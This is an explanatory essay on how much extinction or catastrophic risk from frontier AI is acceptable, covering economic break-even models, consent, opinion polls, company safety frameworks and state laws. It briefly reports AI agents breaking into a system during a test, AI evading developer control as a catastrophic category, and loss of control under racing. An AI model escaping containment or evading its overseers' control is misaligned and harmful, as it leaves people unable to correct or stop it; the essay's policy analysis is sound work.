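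The science writer Philip Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Companies do have a motive to make their products sound powerful, so there is good reason to give little weight to a chief executive's estimate of 25%. Russell replies, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that Sam Altman was warning about extinction before OpenAI existed, and that in 1951, when there were no technology companies to invest in, Alan Turing expected machines to take control. The story has also been inconvenient for OpenAI. The Decoder pointed out that the company's lawyers tried to keep Russell's testimony out of court, although Altman had signed the same 2023 statement about extinction as Russell.

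Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that AGI is too ill-defined for anyone to evaluate it scientifically. Claims about its dangers are therefore hard to falsify. If someone gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and humanity survives, the estimate may still have been right, because it allowed a 90% chance of survival. Nobody could check the estimate after an extinction. A calculation that divides such a number by a regulatory limit to get a factor of 10 million is much less precise than it looks.

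All of this weakens the case for a risk of 10% or 25%, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. If expert opinion is worthless, developers can't use it to reassure the public either. An airline would not get permission to fly a new aircraft by arguing that nobody can estimate its chance of crashing. In his testimony, Russell relied on this point more than on any particular estimate, saying that nothing he had heard from chief executives or other experts gave reason to believe that the risk was anywhere near one in 100 million a year.

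Doubting the high estimates doesn't lower a person's own estimate very far. If a sceptic thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the people who estimate 1% a year are right, and no danger if they are wrong, her own estimate should be 1 in 10,000 a year. That is the HSE's limit for a member of the public and 10,000 times Russell's limit. To get below Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, she would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that they are wrong.

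Hardly anyone can be that sure about a complicated question, which is also a problem for Russell's limit. The limit would rule out any technology that informed people can credibly argue might cause extinction, even if they are very probably wrong. The collider's defenders could put the risk below one in 100 million only because similar collisions had been happening in nature for billions of years, and AI developers have no comparable evidence.

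## How much risk could the benefits of AI justify, and who may accept it?

Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year doesn't account for what people might gain from superintelligence. Patients accept dangerous drugs when the benefits are large enough, and a few economists and philosophers have similarly asked what risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. Their answers range from almost zero to 97%, mainly because they make different assumptions about whose interests count and what happens if nobody builds superintelligence now. Even if most people would gain on average, it would not follow that anyone may take the risk on their behalf.

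### The break-even risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out a simple version in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in 2024. He imagines a single choice. If people use advanced AI, it immediately kills everyone with probability δ, and otherwise it makes the economy grow much faster. Let W(AI) be humanity's total future wellbeing if AI succeeds, and W(no AI) its total without AI. Extinction counts as zero. Using AI is then worthwhile on average if (1 − δ) × W(AI) is greater than W(no AI), so the break-even risk is:

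δ* = 1 − W(no AI) / W(AI)

Jones measures wellbeing with a standard formula in which extra money matters less to people as they get richer. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, determines how quickly extra money loses value. If γ is 2, someone who consumes c times today's American average has a wellbeing of 7 − 1/c per year. The 7 reflects how much Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, which implies that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. The average American's wellbeing today is therefore 6. Doubling that person's consumption raises it to 6.5, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

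Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. Wellbeing in later years counts for less, at a net rate of 2% a year after he allows for births and deaths. If consumption grows at rate g, the total over all future years is:

W = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

This comes to 325 without AI and about 341.7 with it. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. That is close to the 5% median estimate in the AI Impacts survey of researchers, so someone who accepted both figures would be nearly indifferent about whether to use AI.

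Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is close to 1, wellbeing keeps rising with wealth, so enough money can justify almost any gamble. Jones finds this implication unappealing and notes that many economists prefer higher values of γ. At those values, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because rich people have little use for more money.

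Longer lives don't lose their value in this way. Extinction and ordinary death both cost people years of life, so a lower death rate directly offsets a risk of extinction. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and makes the break-even risk about six times as high when γ is 2. The answer therefore depends more on whether AI would cure ageing than on how rich it would make people. Jones chose his numbers to illustrate the trade-off and doesn't claim to know the right answer.

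### Why delay has a cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger of extinction from AI to a wide audience, has since argued for taking a large risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Russell, Hunt and Yampolskiy have used, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation might kill her today, but without it she will die before long.

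In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing and most diseases, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it with a risk x of killing everyone gives each person an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if x is below 97%.

The calculation relies on several strong assumptions:

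- Only the interests of people alive today count.
- People must launch superintelligence immediately or never.
- If the launch succeeds, everyone's death rate falls at once.
- A person's thousandth year is worth as much to her as her fiftieth.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot, although they would lose nothing on average. He therefore adds a version of the calculation in which later years are worth less. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

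### Building it later

A patient who could wait for a better surgeon should compare surgery today with surgery next year, rather than with no surgery at all. Most of Bostrom's paper is about this choice. Suppose safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion every year. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. By his formula, people alive today do best to launch once the risk has fallen to:

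p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 5% a year, the option to launch later lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 32%. If the risk started at 50%, people should wait about nine years before launching.

In most of Bostrom's examples, the best delay is less than ten years. Waiting is less useful if safety research is slow, and the launch soon becomes safe enough if it is fast. He expects this research to progress fastest just after someone has built an AGI, because researchers can then study the actual system. So he favours moving quickly until that point, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before using the system widely.

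This plan works only if researchers can contain an AGI while they study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a period of testing may itself be dangerous. Bostrom worries that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or become permanent.

Jones also acknowledges that waiting may be best while research can still reduce the risk, and that his break-even figures apply once it no longer can. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses. With the corrected code, some pause is best in certain cases.

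### Counting future generations

Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also destroy humanity's future. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasted that long, with ten billion people born every century, there would be 100 trillion people still to come.

Suppose waiting one more year would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000. About 62 million people would die during that year, and superintelligence might have saved them. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the lower risk saves about 8 million lives on average, too few to justify waiting. If future people count equally, it saves about 100 billion lives, or 1,600 times the number of people who would die during the year. Bostrom showed in 2003 that this reasoning could justify very long delays. His 2026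 paper leaves out future generations, though he says a full assessment would have to consider them.

Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival shouldn't wait for the risk from AI to reach zero, because a pandemic or a war could end humanity first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) balances these dangers against the risk from AI. If superintelligence would eliminate the other dangers, and safety research progresses as Bostrom assumes, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to h/(h + r), where h is the yearly chance of extinction from those other dangers and r is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk from AI. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI add up to a little under 10% over a century, or roughly 0.1% a year. The table uses that figure to compare the highest risks at which launching is better than waiting.

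| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | If only people alive today count | If only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 9% |
| 5% | 32% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.4% |

The columns differ so much because an average person's chance of dying this year is about 25 times humanity's chance of dying out. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% today and falls by 5% a year. People alive now would gain from an immediate launch, but humanity would have its best chance of survival if the launch were delayed about 46 years, by which time most of today's adults would be dead.

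Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also worried that selfish decision-makers would accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the danger, because they would tempt these decision-makers to launch sooner.

How counting future people changes the acceptable risk depends on the benefits AI brings. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight pushes the break-even risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. That result compares using AI now with never using it. If people can build it later, most future generations will get the longer lives anyway, so their benefit no longer justifies accepting a 90% risk now.

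### Chosen risks and imposed risks

Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, who decides about her own operation, a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who would have refused.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring a similar benefit.

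Starr assumed that people find the risks they already live with acceptable, but they may not know about those risks or be able to avoid them. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies, including swimming and nuclear power. The respondents thought most of these should be safer. They would accept more risk from activities that were more beneficial or voluntary, and wanted stricter standards for dangers that were unfamiliar, hard to control or potentially catastrophic. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but superintelligence has every feature that made these people demand more safety.

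Some of this caution may be a mistake. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. In Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026), he gives the example of people who think flying is more dangerous than driving, when the opposite is true. Better statistics ought to change their minds, but are less relevant to someone who objects to a risk because another person imposed it on her, since she may already agree about how large it is.

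### A justification for each person

Sven Ove Hansson thinks that standard risk analysis ignores this objection. It adds up everyone's risks and benefits, so a large gain for one person can outweigh a danger to another. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts instead from each person's right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when that right can be overridden. An absolute right would forbid driving, and society could not function if everyone could veto every risk. Hansson concludes that people may expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but pedestrians also benefit from food deliveries and ambulances that use the same roads.

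By this standard, an average gain is not enough to justify superintelligence, because people would gain very different amounts. In Jones's model with γ at 2 and no change in the death rate, someone who consumes half the American average breaks even at a 10% risk of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average breaks even at 2.4%. Poorer people gain more from growth if they get their share of it.

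The acceptable risk also depends on age. If safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year, launching is better than waiting under Bostrom's formula when the risk is below about 70% for someone with eight years to live, or about 21% for someone with 70 years. The 21% figure is probably too high for a healthy child, because the formula assumes a constant yearly chance of death and the child's is very low for decades.

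Averages also don't show who would die. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of humanity killed, so a launch certain to kill 30% of people would count the same as a 30% chance that everyone dies. Jones's model also treats such cases alike, though he acknowledges that many people would not. If the victims were known in advance, nobody could tell them that the launch was in their interest.

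Hansson's criterion could permit superintelligence that carried some risk, if the risk were small enough and everyone had a secure claim to a fair share of the benefits. They would need that claim before launch, because nobody can compensate the victims of extinction. The criterion is harder to apply to future generations, because they would never exist if humanity died out, and philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong anyone.

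### How companies choose

AI companies currently decide how fast to build. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit that maximised the companies' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1%.

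Each company in the race gets the full advantage of arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger. The model's speed limit is based only on what the companies themselves would lose in a catastrophe, and it still slows them substantially. One company slowing down alone would achieve far less.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates. But if the real incentives are anything like this, a company may be taking a risk that its own leaders would prefer everyone to avoid. The industry's current speed would then be poor evidence that even the people setting it think the risk is worth taking.

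### What Americans tell pollsters

An elected government has a better claim than a company to accept risks for its citizens, and American polls suggest that most voters would want it to be cautious. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. The pollsters first described superhuman AI as far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks, and mentioned that it was controversial. 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop it until it is safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Those who said "never" were 30% of all respondents.

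The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, sponsored the survey. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute describes the condition for going ahead both as proof of safety and as scientific agreement, which are different kinds of guarantee. Respondents also saw the appeal of Bostrom's argument: 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% considered possible extinction a good reason not to.

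Agreement was even higher in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The institute, which favours regulation, found that 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People tend to agree with statements in polls, so the questions that made voters choose between options are more informative. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards (66%) to a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe (21%). They preferred the same ban (63%) to no regulation (17%).

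The options respondents were given may also explain why a September 2026 poll found stronger support for restricting AI. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

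One of the sponsors, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants America to stay ahead of China in technology, not a campaigner for AI safety. Its nationally representative survey with Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed.

These polls are good evidence that Americans want safety rules, but much weaker evidence about how small a risk would satisfy them, because people can mean very different things by "safe". The polls also leave out the roughly 96% of humanity who live outside the United States and would face the same risk of extinction.

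By Bostrom's reasoning, older people have the most to gain from developing AI quickly. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Bostrom suggests that people's views may differ from their narrow interests because they expect a higher risk or a smaller benefit than he does, or because they care about their grandchildren. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls it "abhorrent" to argue for accelerating AI in present circumstances.

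## Which risk thresholds have been proposed or adopted for frontier AI?

To satisfy the voters in those polls, rules would have to specify how dangerous an AI model may be. Since 2023 a dozen companies have published policies that try to do this for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. The European Union, California and New York have laws that build on such policies. Almost all their thresholds describe what a model can do, and none of the leading policies or laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

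### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. For example, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a threshold under which an AI system must not add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to do X amount of economic damage. A capability threshold names an ability, and once a model has it, the developer must add safeguards or stop.

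OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity is a capability threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of this and similar thresholds. One way for a model to reach High is to automate a whole cyber operation against "reasonably hardened targets". Testers can check this by building a copy of a well-defended company network and seeing whether the model breaks in and steals the data on its own, without having to estimate how many criminals would use the model or how much damage they would do.

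Koessler and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Some invented numbers show how this could work:

1. A government decides that no AI model may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage.
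2. Analysts estimate that if a model could break into a well-defended network unaided, 40 criminal groups a year would use it to attempt a huge attack. Each would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing that much damage. Together they would add about 1 percentage point, ten times the limit.
3. The ability to break into such a network unaided therefore becomes the capability threshold. A model that has it needs safeguards that stop at least nine in ten attempts.

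From then on, the developer only has to test the model and its safeguards. The analysts' estimates may be badly wrong, but a critic can see them and argue that there would be 400 groups rather than 40. If a company starts with the capability threshold, outsiders can't tell what level of risk it had in mind.

American nuclear regulators similarly moved from safety goals to working targets and detailed engineering rules. AI companies have mostly written detailed rules without setting a safety goal, which is also the part a company has least right to choose. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and Özcan finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk for reactors, aircraft, food and medicines.

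Capability thresholds can also be vague. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. People could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as automating a whole operation.

### The Seoul commitments and the EU code

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitment is voluntary and doesn't require companies to state any probability. In a parallel statement, 27 countries and the European Union said they would also work on thresholds. In January 2026, Jackson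 and colleagues reported that nobody had yet published an authoritative set that everyone accepted.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more legal weight because developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The code's safety chapter covers four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the AI, and harmful manipulation of people.

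For each danger, the company must define measurable "tiers", mainly in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it isn't, the company may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. The company chooses the criteria but must justify them to the EU's AI Office. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

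A margin for error helps only if the limit itself is set correctly, and the code lets the company set the limit. Its instructions for estimating risk are also loose. The code asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define the phrase and that experts don't agree on what it means.

### What the companies have adopted

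METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that developers decide in advance which abilities would require which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve policies of this kind. The table compares three of the best known with the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and none of the five states a probability.

| Policy | Who decides | What crossing a threshold triggers |
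|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company, with outside input | More safeguards or, in the extreme, no development or release |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Each company, under the AI Office's supervision | No further development, sale or use while the risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI (2025) | Its leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
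| Google DeepMind (2025) | An internal governance body | Tighter security against theft of the model, and a safety case before release |
| Anthropic (2026) | Its leaders | More safeguards, but a pause only if the company has a significant lead |

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It rates a model High if the model could amplify existing ways of causing "severe harm", and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

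Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for hacking if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so this is nearly a risk threshold. But the definition has no figure for how much additional harm counts, so two testers with the same results could disagree about whether a model had reached the level.

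Anthropic made the firmest promise and has since withdrawn it. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety plans and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Outsiders may learn more from the risk reports than they did from the old policy. But Anthropic could now treat two equally dangerous models differently depending on how far behind its rivals were.

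Some companies use numerical thresholds, though not for the risk of catastrophe. One of the thresholds set by Magic, a small developer of coding AI, is a model that cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold. Meta's thresholds include automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. xAI's 2025 policy required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biological weapons. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 phrasings of a question would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The limit also doesn't measure how much an answer would help the attacker.

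### How the company frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve company policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy, in a version that predates the 2026 rewrite, scored highest at 34%. Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall without new science.

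Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers, which is worrying because thresholds don't cover dangers that nobody has foreseen. Many promises were optional. For instance, a company that says it "may consider" a pause can carry on without breaking its promise.

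The policies rarely gave anyone independent authority to object. Only Anthropic described a senior risk executive in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In other dangerous industries, people in these roles can resist commercial pressure to cut corners.

These scores measure what companies have written down, and a careful company could have a vague policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and they acknowledge that grading involves judgement. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and based their criteria on a risk management framework that some of them had helped write, so graders with other priorities might have given different scores. But the finding about risk tolerance is easy to check, because anyone can read the policies and look for a number.

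Jackson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about hacking a few months later. They found that company thresholds were typically not based on specific accounts of who would attack whom and how, and that government thresholds were vague. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the danger of AI-assisted hacking but had set no threshold for it.

### Catastrophe in American law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading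 the control of its developer or user.

The HSE's criterion for industrial accidents also uses a figure of fifty deaths, but it includes a maximum frequency of one in 5,000 a year. California's definition sets a severity floor, which determines how bad an outcome must be for the law to apply, but no tolerance level, which would limit how likely that outcome may be. One developer could accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of such an incident and another only 1 in a million, and neither would exceed any limit in the definition.

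The law lets large developers choose the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but they must publish a framework that explains those thresholds and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company with a lax framework is therefore less likely to be fined than one with a strict framework, though customers or investors might punish it for the laxity.

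New York's legislature at first went further. In June 2025 it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. It did not put a number on "unreasonable", but the ban would still have set a real limit, because American courts routinely decide whether someone took an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and uses a definition of catastrophic risk similar to California's.

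*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposed national framework in which duties to test models, whistleblower protections and legal liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which the proposal never defines. A government centre would later work out how to measure dangerous abilities, together with the companies whose models it would be measuring. The institute, a think tank, warns that if Congress overrides state AI laws first, the state rules could disappear before the federal ones can work.

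In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to regulate themselves. Press accounts describe commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no risk threshold. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but would need a separately defined limit to judge whether the remaining risk was too high.

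### Proposals with numbers

Russell's proposed limit of a one in 100 million chance per year is the best-known threshold for extinction risk, but no government or major developer has adopted it. Researchers who work on smaller catastrophes have mostly proposed methods for setting limits rather than specific limits.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Berkeley researchers, argues for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because waiting for perfect data would leave developers with no thresholds at all. It covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons of mass destruction to discrimination. It advises developers to compare what people can do with and without a model, to treat a "substantial" increase in risk differently from a "minimal" one, and to leave a margin of safety. These recommendations are more specific than most company policies, but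 someone still has to decide how large an increase counts as "substantial".

Some of the same researchers have since called for quantitative thresholds. In their paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues propose building these thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. They apply the method to phishing, in which an attacker's message tricks someone into giving up a password or money.

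Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of phishing emails get past the spam filter, 5% of recipients click on them, and 10% of those clicks lead to a serious theft. The chance that an email succeeds is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 1,000. If tests show that 15% of recipients click on emails written by a new AI model, the chance triples. If better filters then let through only 5% of emails, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,300, lower than before the model existed. The model's ability to deceive people is the same with either filter, so a capability threshold would give the same result in both cases, although the risk is four times higher with the weaker filter.

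The method works best where data are plentiful, as they are for phishing but not for bioweapons. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and other colleagues concede that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated probabilities for such networks. Neither paper proposes a definitive threshold.

### The cap in AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed scenario in which governments enforce a limit is *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to ban rapid, automated AI research and to publish their methods, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that can outperform top human experts. If researchers still can't make more powerful AI safe, the pause can continue indefinitely.

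This is a cap on capability, tied to what people can control. A reader doubted that methods for controlling untrustworthy AI would work on systems as good as top experts. The reply was that countries would then have to pause at a lower level, "whichever level is low enough that control works". The capability threshold would therefore follow from a safety argument, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend, though without a stated probability.

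Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but thinks every alternative is worse. If companies keep racing, he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI. Like Yudkowsky's remark about a 50% chance, his acceptance of 15% depends on the belief that the risk would otherwise be higher.

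To cap the risk of catastrophe from AI, governments would have to cap the total across all approvals, because small risks add up. If they approved 50 generations of AI, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Nobody knows in advance how many generations there will be, so governments could set a limit on total risk and subtract each approved generation's risk from what remains.

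Governments would also have to agree on whether a system breaks the rules, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the scenario for offering no procedure for this. It gives the example of a Chinese company that gets promising results in 2031 with AI that learns on the job. Such AI would be worth a lot of money, but safety cases at that point in the scenario rely on studying a model before release, and a model that keeps learning could pick up untested abilities.

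Another critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, imagined how a real regulator would handle a new technique. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes too little about the technique, and its model seems subtly smarter. The 200 officials at the American agency are also handling complaints that a European model is biased against minorities and that a data centre in the ocean harms fish. European and American companies copy the technique before the officials have finished discussing it with India. The critic would rather limit chips and the machines that make them, because governments can count physical objects more easily than they can judge ideas. The AI Futures Project considers that option plausible but isn't sure it is better.

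### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many company thresholds concern marginal risk, the risk that a model adds relative to some baseline. This is reasonable because if ten equally capable models are already on sale, withholding an eleventh prevents little harm and denies the public any benefit it would have brought.

Risk can compound when every developer measures its model's added risk against a baseline that includes everyone else's latest model. Suppose each new model is allowed to raise the existing risk of a major cyberattack by up to 10%. Ten such models could raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level, and thirty could raise it to 17 times, without any developer breaking the rule. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

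A model meets Amazon's threshold for hacking if it gives substantial help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so the baseline moves as new research and tools are released. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological weapons instead compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't make OpenAI's own model look safer. But if dangerous knowledge spreads anyway, every new model will eventually exceed a threshold with a fixed baseline, including models that make no practical difference to an attacker.

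Regulators can avoid much of this difficulty because they can restrict all eleven models at once, so the argument that one company's restraint would achieve nothing doesn't apply to them. They can assess how much more dangerous the industry has become since a fixed date and set limits for everyone. They can still consider marginal risk when deciding which models to restrict first.

### Thresholds under competition

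A company that fears losing to its rivals may also change the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

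These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If two companies had the same clause, each could keep its safeguards slightly stronger than the other's had been before the last change, and both companies' safeguards would still end up weaker.

Anthropic defended its 2026 rewrite by arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. That may be true, and in Gan's model of a race, one company achieves far less by slowing down alone than several can by slowing down together. But if Anthropic is right, company thresholds cannot work as thresholds do in aviation, where every manufacturer faces the same limit and none gains an advantage by ignoring it.

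Companies also need some freedom to revise their policies, since early guesses about which abilities are dangerous will sometimes be wrong. Stelling and colleagues compared versions of these policies and found that some promises had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes with their reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. Stating a maximum risk as a number would also make weaker standards easier to spot. Changing a limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 clearly lowers the standard, while it is hard to tell whether changing "significant uplift" to "substantial uplift" does.

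### Do AI thresholds undercut older standards?

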